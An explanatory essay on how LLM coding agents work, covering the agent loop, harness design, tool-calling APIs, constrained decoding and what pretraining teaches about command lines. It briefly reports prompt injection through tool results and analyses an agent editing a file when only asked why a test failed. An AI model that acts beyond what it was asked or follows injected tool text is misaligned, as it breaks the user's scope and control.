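# Where Agentic Behaviour Comes From: The Model, Its Training and the Software Around It

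## What does it mean for a language model to act?

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. It cannot open a file or start a program. But coding products built on language models, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, search through a user's files, run commands, change source code and may take dozens of steps before they stop. In these products, a second program sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results and determines when to stop. Engineers call this program a *harness* (many papers write *scaffold*), and the model and harness together make up an *agent*. There is dispute over which part accounts for what agents do.

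### Tokens and training

A model reads and writes *tokens*: whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, goes through a single use of a model, or *inference*. Software turns the prompt into a list of integers, the model produces further integers one at a time, and software turns those back into text. At step *t* the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability

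*p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

the chance that this token comes next, given all the tokens before it. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A command for a computer comes out of this procedure in the same way as a line of verse.

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one inference call can hold. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so with each call the harness has to send everything the next token should depend on.

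The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that developers set in several stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), which makes the text that people wrote more probable. The resulting *base model* continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. *Midtraining* continues next-token prediction on selected material, such as whole code repositories and records of agents at work. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. For agents, these are successful *trajectories*, which are full records of single runs, with the instructions, actions and results in order. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program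 or a judge scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more probable.

Developers divide these stages differently. The finished model is still a function from text to probabilities, and none of the stages leaves it connected to anyone's computer.

### The agent loop

A working harness can be very short. In the one below, the model has a single tool, a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands on a computer.

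```
messages = [instructions, user_request]
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
    reply = model(messages)            # text in, text out
    messages.append(reply)
    command = find_command(reply)      # look for the agreed format
    if command is None:
        break                          # no command: this is the answer
    output = run_in_shell(command)     # the only contact with the computer
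    messages.append(output)
print(reply)
```

The cycle of request, execution and returned result is called the *agent loop*, and a request in the agreed format is called a *tool call*. Commercial APIs, the interfaces developers use to send text to a model, offer a structured format for tool calls, but a harness can work without it.

The design follows mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness by the Princeton and Stanford researchers behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. According to its project page (*Nano SWE Agent*), the class that runs the loop takes about 100 lines of Python, and the only tool is bash, a common shell. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) points out that the harness picks the commands out of the model's ordinary text. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. Each step only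 adds to a single list of messages, so the list is both the trajectory of the run and the prompt for the next call. The ten lines above use the stopping rule Bolin gives for Codex, in which the loop continues until the model produces a message without a tool call.

Suppose a user asks why the test in a small Python project fails. The project has a function that should take a percentage off a price, and the test checks that 10 per cent off 200 leaves 180.

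| Step | What the model wrote | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | Ran the command and appended two file names, `prices.py` and `test_prices.py` |
| 2 | `cat prices.py` | Ran the command and appended the text of the file, including the line `return price - percent` |
| 3 | `python -m pytest test_prices.py` | Ran the test and appended its report: 190 where the test required 180 |
| 4 | `sed -i 's#price - percent#price * (100 - percent) / 100#' prices.py` | Ran the command, which changed the file and printed nothing, and appended an empty result |
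| 5 | `python -m pytest test_prices.py` | Ran the test again and appended the report of a pass |
| 6 | An explanation that the function had subtracted the percentage as if it were a sum of money | Found no command, left the loop and printed the explanation |

The harness code contains nothing about tests, Python or prices. The order of the steps and the second test run both came from the model. The second run mattered because the edit in step 4 had returned nothing to show whether it had worked. But every fact about this project reached the model only because the harness had copied it into the list of messages.

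Commercial products follow much the same course as this illustrative trace. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Bolin prints an excerpt from a Codex run in which the user asked for a diagram in a README file. The model produced the command `cat README.md` with the directory to run it in, and the harness returned the file's contents under the same identification number as the command.

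Since the model retains nothing between calls, every pass sends the whole history again. If each step adds about *k* tokens, the *n*th request carries about *nk* of them, and a run of *N* steps sends roughly *kN*²/2 in total. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends grows quadratically. The reuse of earlier computation keeps the cost of running the model closer to linear, and once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Run lengths vary a great deal. In Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation, a question about which files are present takes two or three turns, while reworking a module and its tests can take dozens of tool calls. (A turn there means one pass through the loop. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, so the two companies' figures for turns are not comparable.)

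How much a harness can contain beyond these ten lines is clearer from Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design. They write an agent as a pair ⟨*M*, *H*⟩ of model and harness and divide *H* into six components:

- an observation interface, which turns raw signals into something the model can read;
- a context manager, which selects what enters the prompt;
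- a control loop;
- an action interface, which maps the model's output to operations;
- a store for state and files;
- a layer for verification and governance, with tests, permissions and limits.

The short harness has a crude version of the first five. The list of messages is both its context manager and most of its store, and the `for` statement is its control loop. For the sixth, it has only the cap on the number of steps, so it would run a command to delete the project just as it would run one to list the project's files. Guo and colleagues write, "A proposal is not an executed action", and the harness is where a developer can put a check between the two.

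### Removing one part at a time

*How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025) shows what happens without the loop. Thorsten Ball wrote a small chat program around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He sent the model a description of a tool for reading files but had not yet written any code to handle requests for it. When he asked what was in the file `main.go`, the model replied that it would read the file for him. The program printed that reply and waited for his next message without reading the file.

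Ball then replaced the function that ran the conversation with one that looked for tool calls, executed them and returned the results. The model and the description of the tool stayed the same. When he asked for help with a riddle in `secret-file.txt`, the agent this time read the file and solved the riddle, although he had not instructed it to open files that a user mentions.

Earlier in the same post, Ball did the harness's job by hand. He told the model to write `get_weather` with the name of a place whenever he asked about the weather there. He asked about Munich, got back `get_weather(Munich)`, and typed in that it was hot and humid, 28 degrees. The model continued as if a weather service had supplied the figure. It could not check the source, because a result reaches it as text whether a program or a person supplies it.

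The opposite substitution, as a thought experiment, keeps the ten-line harness and puts a much weaker model into it. The model might write `open the test and look`, get an error from the shell, which the harness appends to the messages, and then write the same line again. Or it might write valid commands to no purpose, such as listing one directory twenty times. The harness executes each command as it executed the useful ones, until the count reaches `MAX_STEPS`. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard uses a milder form of this substitution. It runs different models in mini-SWE-agent, which makes the models easier to compare than on a leaderboard where each entrant brings its own harness.

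The substitutions show that the model and the harness are both necessary, but not which matters more. Similarly, a rectangle needs both width and height to have any area, but that is no reason to credit 70 per cent of the area to the width. To find out how much a part matters, one has to vary it among versions that work, by running several competent models in one harness or one model in several harnesses.

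### What counts as an agent

Developers used the word "agent" loosely for years. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gathered 211 definitions from readers on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that people who build these systems had largely converged on a meaning. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives this wording: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Having a goal implies that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal but decided against it, because in some products one model sets goals for another. He also doesn't require a separate memory, because the earlier steps in the conversation already serve as short-term memory.

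Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang had made a different distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* in December 2024. They separate *workflows*, in which code written in advance determines the path through model calls and tools, from *agents*, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow could also handle the failing test. A program would always run the test, send the report and the source file to the model, ask for a corrected version, save it and run the test again. The corrected file might be identical to the one an agent would produce, but the developer would have chosen every step, and the model would only have written the correction.

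In most cases the two definitions pick out the same systems, and Schluntz and Zhang describe agents as typically models that use tools in a loop. The definitions differ on whether a loop is enough to make a system an agent. In one workflow from the Anthropic post, one model call writes a draft and another criticises it, over repeated rounds. This loop has a goal, but it is still a workflow because neither call determines what happens next. The choice of the next action is therefore the better criterion, and from here on "agent" means a model and a harness working together, with the model choosing the next action. The boundary is not sharp, because a harness can leave most steps open and still force a test run at the end.

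"Agent" is also used in other ways. OpenAI's press material for its 2025 developer conference, which Willison (2025) quoted with some exasperation, defined an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. That definition describes a result and would also cover a good workflow. Bolin in places uses "agent" for the harness alone, and Wright (2026), in *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, complains of people who use it for the model alone. Because the word has been used for the model, the harness and the whole system, some of the disagreement about where agency comes from is hard to define precisely.

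### Capability, disposition and access

The user in the worked example asked *why* the test failed. An explanation would have answered the question, but the agent also changed the file. Three separate conditions had to hold for that to happen, and people often treat them as one.

The first is *capability*, which here means that the model could find the fault and write a correct repair. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, adopts a philosophical definition: a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). If the harness had cut off the test report before the line with the two numbers, the agent might have failed even though the model was just as competent.

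A model's *disposition*, which researchers often call its *propensity*, is what it tends to do when several courses of action are open. Here, the model tended to repair a fault when a user had only asked about it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a formal difference between propensity and capability. Capability is monotonic, meaning that more of it makes success on a task more likely. A propensity can have an ideal band, with too little and too much both leading to failure. For example, an agent is useless for repairs if it never edits without explicit permission, and dangerous if it edits whatever it reads. The same paper criticises existing tests of propensity for confusing it with capability when the test situations differ in difficulty.

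Dispositions are also harder to establish in advance than capabilities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links propensity to the conditions of deployment, so a result from one setting may no longer hold when the setting changes. The less a company knows about those conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

*Access* covers the tools, permissions and connections that the set-up provides. The shell in the example could write to `prices.py`. With a read-only disk, step 4 would have returned an error. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities open to a system. In its example, a system capable of using email cannot do so without the infrastructure to send it. Access is a setting in Claude Code. In Manual mode the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, and in Plan mode it proposes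 changes without editing the source files.

If the agent had left the file alone, the reason could have been that the model did not find the fault, that it treated the question as a request for information only, or that the disk was read-only. An observer can separate these cases by changing one condition at a time, first asking outright for a repair and then granting permission to write. Without such tests, an agent's inaction is weak evidence about its model.

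The literature does not always distinguish between capability and access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a whole system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources available to it. Treating the whole system as the unit makes sense for risk assessment, but this definition counts access as part of capability, so a model gains a capability whenever somebody connects it to a database.

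Capability, access and disposition cannot be neatly divided between the model and the harness. Codex, for example, restricts what its shell can do and also describes those restrictions in the prompt, so a setting that governs access can influence the model's choices as well. Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code users that if the agent follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit (a saved set of code changes), the rule may have come from text that the harness inserted. A user who did not know about that text would naturally attribute the habit to the model.

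### Three answers

Some engineers hold that agentic behaviour belongs to the model. Huntley, in *how to build a coding agent*, describes Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Code and their competitors as a small number of lines of code running in a loop, with the model doing all the hard work. Ball built his file-editing agent in under 400 lines, most of them routine, and concluded that an agent consists of a model, a loop and enough tokens. Both men were working on Amp, which is itself a harness, so playing down the harness went against their commercial interest, and their view deserves some weight for that reason. But the number of lines is a poor measure of what a harness contributes, because a short program may still contain design choices that matter. Ball adds that developers had already trained these models to use tools, and his short program depended on that training.

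Others attribute the behaviour mainly to the harness. Wright argues that when people report what "my model" is doing, they are usually describing what the harness orchestrates, and he observes that one model behaves differently in different products. The observation is sound, but any systematic difference between products with the same model has to come from something other than the model. It doesn't show how much would change if someone kept the product and replaced the model. A letter to readers of DeepLearning.AI, *build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*, raises a more practical objection to the first answer. It grants that a few lines of code can produce a highly autonomous agent, but calls the result "highly unreliable" and adds that hardly any commercially valuable systems at the time worked that way. Most had far more code to guide each step.

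Guo and colleagues give the third answer, that performance is a property of the pairing. Let *S*(*M*, *H*) be the share of tasks that an agent with model *M* and harness *H* completes. If performance depends mainly on the model, then *S*(*M*₁, *H*) − *S*(*M*₂, *H*) should be large for competent models of different strength, while *S*(*M*, *H*₁) − *S*(*M*, *H*₂) should be small for any two reasonable harnesses. If it depends mainly on the harness, the reverse should hold. If it depends on the pairing, the gap between two harnesses should change with the model, so a harness that helps one model may do little for another or even lower its score. In that case, there is no general figure for how much the harness contributes.

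An agent can complete its task and also do things nobody requested, so success rates cover only part of the question. The same three answers apply to the unrequested edit of `prices.py`, which may come from a tendency that training put into the weights, an instruction in the harness's opening message, or a tendency that appears only under certain instructions.

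## What comes through the API, and what must the developer build?

To credit agentic behaviour to the model or to the harness, an observer must be able to tell them apart. This is hard for a developer who uses a model through an API, because the provider also runs software around the model, and every request and response passes through that software.

### One request from end to end

Suppose an application has to answer the question of what the weather is in San Francisco. Its developer sends the question to the API together with a description of a tool. The description could look like this, adapted from the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*:

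```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Reports today's weather for one town or city.",
 "input_schema": {"type": "object",
                  "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
                  "required": ["location"]}}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for structured data. The part under `input_schema` is a *schema*, which specifies the arguments a call must contain and their types. The code that looks up the weather is kept separately on the developer's machine, and the model never receives it.

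The model's only input is a sequence of tokens, so the service writes the tool's description into the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which starts with a statement that the model has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the schemas and the developer's own *system prompt* (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). According to *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts functions into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on". Developers pay for the text the service adds. With Claude Opus 5.5, the fixed part is 286 tokens, not counting tool descriptions.

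A model's only information about a tool comes from the tool's description and the model's training, so the description's wording matters. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance. OpenAI advises developers to check whether an intern could use the function correctly from the description alone. It also recommends offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Neither company publishes measurements alongside this advice.

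In Anthropic's example, the model responded with a request to call `get_weather` with the argument `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}`. Each response also includes a *stop reason*, a code for why generation ended, which here was `tool_use`. The developer's program then looked up the weather and sent a second request containing the question, the tool call and the result (15 degrees and partly cloudy). The second response contained the answer for the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the application specifies the available operations and the model determines when and how to call them.

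How a model handles an incomplete question depends a good deal on its training. Anthropic reports that when a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for the location, whereas Claude Sonnet may fill in New York. The schema allows both responses because it requires a location but provides no way to check where it came from.

### The tokens of a tool call

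Anthropic's published template has a placeholder where the formatting instructions go. OpenAI has published the whole format for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The format, called Harmony, is a *chat template*, a rule for turning a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. OpenAI warns in its guide that the models will not work correctly without it.

Harmony uses *special tokens*, which mark structure in the way that punctuation marks it in a sentence. The software that prepares the prompt (the renderer) first rewrites the JSON description of the weather tool in a notation borrowed from the programming language TypeScript:

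```
// Gets the current weather in the provided location.
type get_current_weather = (_: {
  location: string,
}) => any;
```

The prompt ends with the opening of a message from the model, which the model has to continue. In OpenAI's example it first produces a line of reasoning, to the effect that it needs this function, and then the call:

| Token number or text | Function |
|---|---|
| 200006 | Opens a message |
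| `assistant` | Gives the role: this message comes from the model |
| 200005 | Announces the name of a channel |
| `commentary to=functions.get_current_weather` | Names the channel for function calls, then the tool that should receive the message |
| 200003 | Announces a data type |
| `json` | Gives the data type |
| 200008 | Ends the header and begins the content |
| `{"location":"San Francisco"}` | Gives the arguments |
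| 200012 | Marks the end of a tool call |

The model produced every item in the table, including the numbered markers, by ordinary next-token prediction. Token 200012 signals the software running the model to stop sampling. Nothing in the weights halts the process. If the software ignored the marker, it would keep sampling, and the model might well make up a weather result, since a tool result normally follows a call.

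Once the developer's code has run, the renderer appends the result as a new message under the tool's name, and the model runs again on the entire sequence. Harmony normally drops old reasoning after the model has given a final answer, but the software must keep it between a call and its result because the model is still partway through. A company that serves gpt-oss can get such details wrong. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that mapping API messages to Harmony incorrectly will, at minimum, make function calling worse. Two services running identical weights could therefore differ in how well they use tools.

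The small harness described earlier picked commands out of ordinary text. Anthropic advises against this in commercial work and regards a developer's pattern-matching code as a sign that the decision should have been a tool call. Yet Anthropic's own template includes a statement to the model that the service parses its output with regular expressions, which are a form of pattern matching. Structured tool calls therefore still have to be found in the model's text, but the provider does this instead of the developer.

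### Where the tool runs

Anthropic sorts tools by who defines them and who runs them. It says the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that the developer both defines and runs. Such a tool might query a company's orders or send a message through its internal systems.

Anthropic writes the definitions for a few common tools, and the developer supplies the code that runs them: a shell, a text editor, desktop control, browser control and a memory for notes. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* shows how the work is divided. The model can ask to view a file, create one, insert text at a line or replace one string with another. The developer must write the function that carries out the request, validate file paths and check permissions, and should ideally make backups. If the string to replace occurs in several places, the developer's code should return an error asking for more context,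 and the model can then try a longer string.

Anthropic describes the editor's schema as built into the model. Developers cannot change it, because Anthropic trained Claude on successful trajectories that use these exact definitions. Including the tool still adds 974 input tokens on recent models, so the service evidently puts a good deal of text about the tool into the prompt, and training has not made that text unnecessary.

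Other tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer only has to switch them on. When the model requests a search, the agent loop runs on those servers too, so a single request from the developer's program can involve several calls to the model.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives a default limit of 10 loop iterations per request. If the model is still working at that limit, the API returns an unfinished response with the stop reason `pause_turn`. The developer's program then sends this response back unaltered, without a new message from the user, and the model continues. A task of 25 iterations would take three requests at the default setting. If the model has been executing code, the program must also return the identifier of the *container*, the isolated environment where the code ran. Otherwise the work resumes in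 a new container without the earlier files.

One sort of loop may also have to wait for the other. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a model that requests, in one response, a web page to be fetched by Anthropic and a command to be run on the developer's computer. Anthropic's service returns the response without fetching the page. Once the developer's program has run the command and sent back the result, the service fetches the page and the model continues. The developer can also list the web domains that a search may use, but relies on Anthropic to enforce the list.

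### Valid calls and good calls

A program that expects the number 2 may crash on the word "two". Training makes such errors rarer, but a model that draws tokens from a probability distribution can still draw a wrong one. The service can rule out these errors by restricting which tokens the model can emit, a technique called *constrained decoding* or grammar-constrained sampling.

The service first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. At each step the grammar determines a set *A*ₜ of tokens that could continue a valid call. The service then draws the next token *x* from an altered distribution *q*:

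*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*), summed over all *y* in *A*ₜ, if *x* is in *A*ₜ,

and *q*(*x*) = 0 otherwise. Here *p* is the model's own distribution, given everything before this point.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that after `"passengers":` the model gives 0.3 to the digit 2, 0.1 to the digit 3 and 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text. The grammar excludes the quotation mark, which guarantees a number and raises the probabilities of 2 and 3 to 0.75 and 0.25. But 2 is still three times as likely as 3, because that preference comes from the weights. If three people want to fly, the model will most likely produce a valid call with the wrong number of passengers.

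The guarantee also has gaps. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the grammar does not support minimum and maximum values, so a plain integer type would allow a booking for minus five passengers. Anthropic's flight example avoids this by listing the numbers 1 to 10 as the only permitted values. A response that reaches its token limit may break off in the middle of a call, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and fixed values may be capitalised incorrectly. For gpt-oss, OpenAI says that a schema in the prompt influences the output but does not guarantee that it will match, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines has to build the grammar too.

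The service formats tool calls, but it can also restrict the model's choice of whether to make one and which tool to use. Both companies have a setting called `tool_choice`. By default the model may call a tool or answer directly, but the developer can forbid calls, require one, or require a particular tool. Anthropic says it forces a call by writing the start of the model's reply, so that the reply begins inside a tool call and the model has to complete it. A forced call skips the reasoning that the model would otherwise write first, leaving the weights to fill in the arguments.

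Anthropic no longer lets developers force a tool call on several of its newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, return an error if a request tries to do so, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for the tool in the prompt instead. Developers can still forbid tools altogether. OpenAI's guide still describes forced calls as an option, so how far a developer can overrule the model's choice of action depends on the provider and the model.

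### How the boundary moved

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the API as "tokens in, tokens out" when Claude was opened to developers in 2023. One request produced one completion, and the developer had to build everything else. A developer who wanted the model to use a tool had to invent a format, explain it in the prompt and search the reply for text in that format.

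On 13 June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) says that the company had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a function was needed and to produce JSON that fits the function's description. So at this stage even the formatting came from training, and the API gained fields for describing functions. The developer still had to run the functions. OpenAI also warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that lead the model to take unintended actions, and it recommended asking the user to confirm before an application sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase. The developer had to build this confirmation step because the API had no information about which actions mattered to the user.

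Providers then began to supply the tools. Anthropic released the first version of its text editor definition in October 2024, though developers still had to execute the edits themselves. OpenAI dates its Responses API, with tools such as web search and file search, to 11 March 2025. The company later added a shell and a hosted container. As OpenAI describes it, the model proposes commands and the platform runs them in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* says that the company also trained those models to use tools within their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer.

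The Responses API can also handle some of the record-keeping. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the second request contains the tool's result and an identifier for the first response instead of the earlier messages. The service can retrieve the earlier conversation, though the model still has to read it. Developers must use this newer API for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

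By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling the harness as a service. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service in which a developer specifies a task, a model, tools and an environment in one call. OpenAI runs the Codex harness and sends the tool calls to a *sandbox*, an isolated place for running code, which may be on the developer's own machines. Anthropic has a similar product in beta. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends the ordinary Messages API, which it describes as direct access to the model, to developers who want to write their own loop.

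In Anthropic's hosted product, the harness runs separately from the sandbox, and a log of every model call, tool call and result connects them. The log is stored outside both, so a run can resume after a container fails. The product also keeps passwords and access tokens in a separate store that the model's code can't reach. A long task may depend on these features, though they have little to do with intelligence.

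Anthropic says another benefit of the hosted harness is that it changes along with the models. But this makes it harder to tell where an agent's behaviour comes from. A developer who switches to a new model and finds the agent better at long tasks may also have received a new harness the same day, without changing any code.

### Who does what

What the developer must build now depends on which product they buy. The first two arrangements in the table use an ordinary model API. The details follow Anthropic's documentation except where the table names OpenAI.

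| Job | Developer runs the tools | Provider runs the tools | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action | The model, unless the developer forbids or (on some models) forces a call | The model, within the tools that the developer has switched on | The model, within the developer's configuration |
| Formatting it | The model writes the call; the service parses it and can enforce the schema | The model and the service | The model and the provider's harness |
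| Executing it | The developer's program | The provider's servers | A sandbox at the provider or on the developer's machines |
| Keeping memory | The developer's program resends the history; OpenAI's Responses API can store it | The service during a request; the developer's program between requests | The provider stores the session |
| Granting permission | The developer's program can check each call before running it | The developer enables tools and limits domains; the provider enforces this | The developer sets the rules; the provider's harness applies them |
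| Stopping | The model ends its turn, or a limit in the service or the developer's loop intervenes | The model, or the provider's limit on iterations | The model or the provider's harness; the developer can interrupt |

Choosing the action is the only job that stays mainly with the model in every column. Stopping depends partly on the surrounding software. Anthropic lists seven stop reasons, and several of them record that a limit was reached, such as the token limit, the size of the context window or the maximum number of iterations in the server-side loop. The developer's program can also cause what the API reports as a natural ending. Anthropic warns that if the program adds a line of text after each tool result, the model may return an empty reply. The history then contains a user message after every result, and the model continues the pattern by ending its turn. An observer might blame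 the model for stopping early, although the added text caused it.

Refusals have the same problem. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are separate from the model's choice of words, can end a response with the code `refusal`. A developer can also have the service retry certain refused requests on another Claude model, and the returned text then comes from that model instead of the one first requested. Neither result alone shows how a single set of weights is disposed to behave.

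Open-weight models are a useful comparison because the download contains little besides the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser and a Python interpreter, and the model tends to produce well-formed requests for both, but the download includes neither. The new owner has to render the prompt in Harmony, stop at the right token, enforce any schema, run the tools and return the results. A customer of a commercial API may get all of this from the provider, and in the most complete products gets the agent loop as well. Behaviour seen through an API therefore can't be attributed to the weights alone. Even a test of a bare model through an API includes a hidden prompt and a parser, and a test of a hosted agent includes a complete harness that the tester did not write and may not be able to inspect.

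## What do models learn about command lines and code from pretraining?

A commercial model goes through several stages of training, so its behaviour alone doesn't show at which stage it learned to run a test or respond to an error. A base model has only been through pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining data usually contains almost no records of agents at work. The data does contain a lot of text by and for people who use a command line, and a model that predicts this text well has already learned something about choosing commands.

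### Command lines in the training data

Companies rarely publish the data they train on. The Stack v2 is an exception, an open collection of source code and related text that the BigCode project built from Software Heritage, a public archive. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection and the StarCoder2 models trained on it. The largest model has 15 billion weights and was trained on 913 billion unique tokens, repeated about four and a half times.

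| Material | Amount in that training set | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Shell scripts | 13.5 GB, 10 million files | Sequences of commands, usually without their output |
| PowerShell and batch files | 3.5 GB, 1.7 million files | The same for Windows |
| Makefiles | 5.2 GB, 2.8 million files | Commands that build a program, and what depends on what |
| Dockerfiles | 1.2 GB, 1.9 million files | Steps for installing software on a fresh system |
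| Markdown files | 244 GB, 81 million files | README files and installation guides, among much else |
| Pull requests | 19.5 billion tokens | Proposed changes to code, reviewers' comments and revised changes |
| Issues | 11.1 billion tokens | Bug reports and the discussion that followed |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 billion tokens | Questions about programming, with answers and votes |
| Structured notebooks | 14.7 billion tokens | Explanation, code and output, in order |
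| Documentation | 1.6 billion tokens | Manuals, tutorials and free textbooks |

The first four rows come to 23 GB, about 1.2 per cent of the 1,923 GB that Lozhkov and colleagues list for 32 popular languages. The share was small in the previous version too, with shell scripts making up 0.4 per cent of the training mix for *StarCoder* (2023) and GitHub issues 7.1 per cent. But even 13.5 GB of shell scripts is roughly four billion tokens, if a token averages three to four bytes. The training data for general-purpose models mixes code with a lot of other text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model from Tencent, lists 1,400 billion tokens of code in a cleaned collection of 8,700 billion.

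Scripts alone show which commands are used together, but seldom what happened when someone ran them. Terminal sessions pasted into bug reports, answers and installation guides do show this, but The Stack v2 has no category for them, so its tables give no total. When cleaning the dataset, Lozhkov and colleagues cut long comments in issues to 100 lines by removing the middle and keeping the last 20 lines. A long pasted log would therefore lose much of the run but keep its end, where the error message often appears.

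Notebooks are the largest documented source of code paired with results. In a notebook, a programmer writes some text, runs a block of code and sees the output beneath it. The Stack v2 includes a structured version of 4.6 million notebooks that keeps this order. It uses markers to separate text, code and output, and another marker for code that printed nothing. Published notebooks are tidier than the original work because authors can delete failed attempts.

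Pretraining data contains less change history than one might expect. For source code, Lozhkov and colleagues took only the latest version of each repository's main branch, so earlier versions enter mainly through pull requests. Their filters and length limit left 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, points out that a merged pull request shows which files a developer changed, but not how the developer found them, what else they read or which test results made them revise the code.

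### Predicting a command and choosing one

Suppose a bug report contains this session, shortened for illustration:

```
$ python server.py
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'flask'
$ pip install flask
Successfully installed flask
$ python server.py
OSError: Address already in use
$ lsof -i :5000
```

The author ran `python server.py` twice. The first time, the error showed that the Flask package was missing, and the author installed it. The second time, another program was using the network port the server needed, and the author typed a command to list the programs using port 5000. Because the author ran the same command both times, a model has to use the output to predict both next steps well. It also has to supply the number 5000, which doesn't appear earlier in the session but is Flask's default port.

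In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything observed so far. Write *a*ₜ for the *t*th command, *o*ₜ for its output and *c*ₜ for the whole session before the *t*th command. The log-probability of a session with *T* commands then splits into two sums:

log *p*(session) = Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) + Σ log *p*(*o*ₜ | *c*ₜ, *a*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *T*.

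The terms in the first sum have exactly the form of a policy. Those in the second sum predict what the computer will print, so they are a rough model of the machine. Pretraining improves both because it typically applies no *loss masking*, which means leaving chosen tokens out of the quantity that training minimises, as Singhal and colleagues note. No one has to label the commands as actions. A model that lowers its average error on such documents gets better at predicting what a person would type next, and a harness can execute that prediction.

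In pretraining, a model learns to imitate authors by predicting the commands they typed, whether or not those commands worked. The authors may have known things that the text doesn't show. For example, a developer who knows a project opens `config/settings.py` without first listing the directory. A model trained on many such sessions may do the same in a project that has no such file. More sessions of the same kind won't correct this, because they also leave out what the developer knew.

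A model can predict some output with near certainty, such as the error for a missing package, but it can't predict the contents of an unfamiliar directory. Lozhkov and colleagues' training data included about four million programs, each paired with the lower-level code that a compiler made from it, which trains a model more directly in predicting what a machine will produce. Half the examples go from source to compiled code and half go the other way. Their largest model did better than the much bigger DeepSeekCoder-33B on tests of reasoning about what code does when it runs, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit that result to any one source of data.

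Commands are only a small part of what a model learns from a pretraining corpus. The corpus contains much more ordinary code, and systems such as CodeAct and Code Mode draw on this by having the model write programs to carry out its actions.

### Why a base model invents the output

Suppose a terminal session ends with a command that lists the programs using port 5000. A base model that continues the text will most likely write the table of programs itself, with an identification number for each, because output usually follows a command in the documents it learned from. Pretraining doesn't distinguish text the model should produce from text it should wait for, such as the output of a command.

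If the invented table gives the program the number 4312, the likely next command is `kill 4312`, which stops that program. This is a plausible continuation of the document, but on a real computer 4312 might belong to an unrelated program or to nothing at all, so running the command could stop the wrong program or have no effect.

A harness for a base model therefore has to interrupt. The simplest way is to use the layout of the document:

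```
text = examples + task + "\n$ "
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
    command = model(text, stop="\n")     # stop at the end of the line
    output = run_in_shell(command)       # the real result
    text += command + "\n" + output + "\n$ "
```

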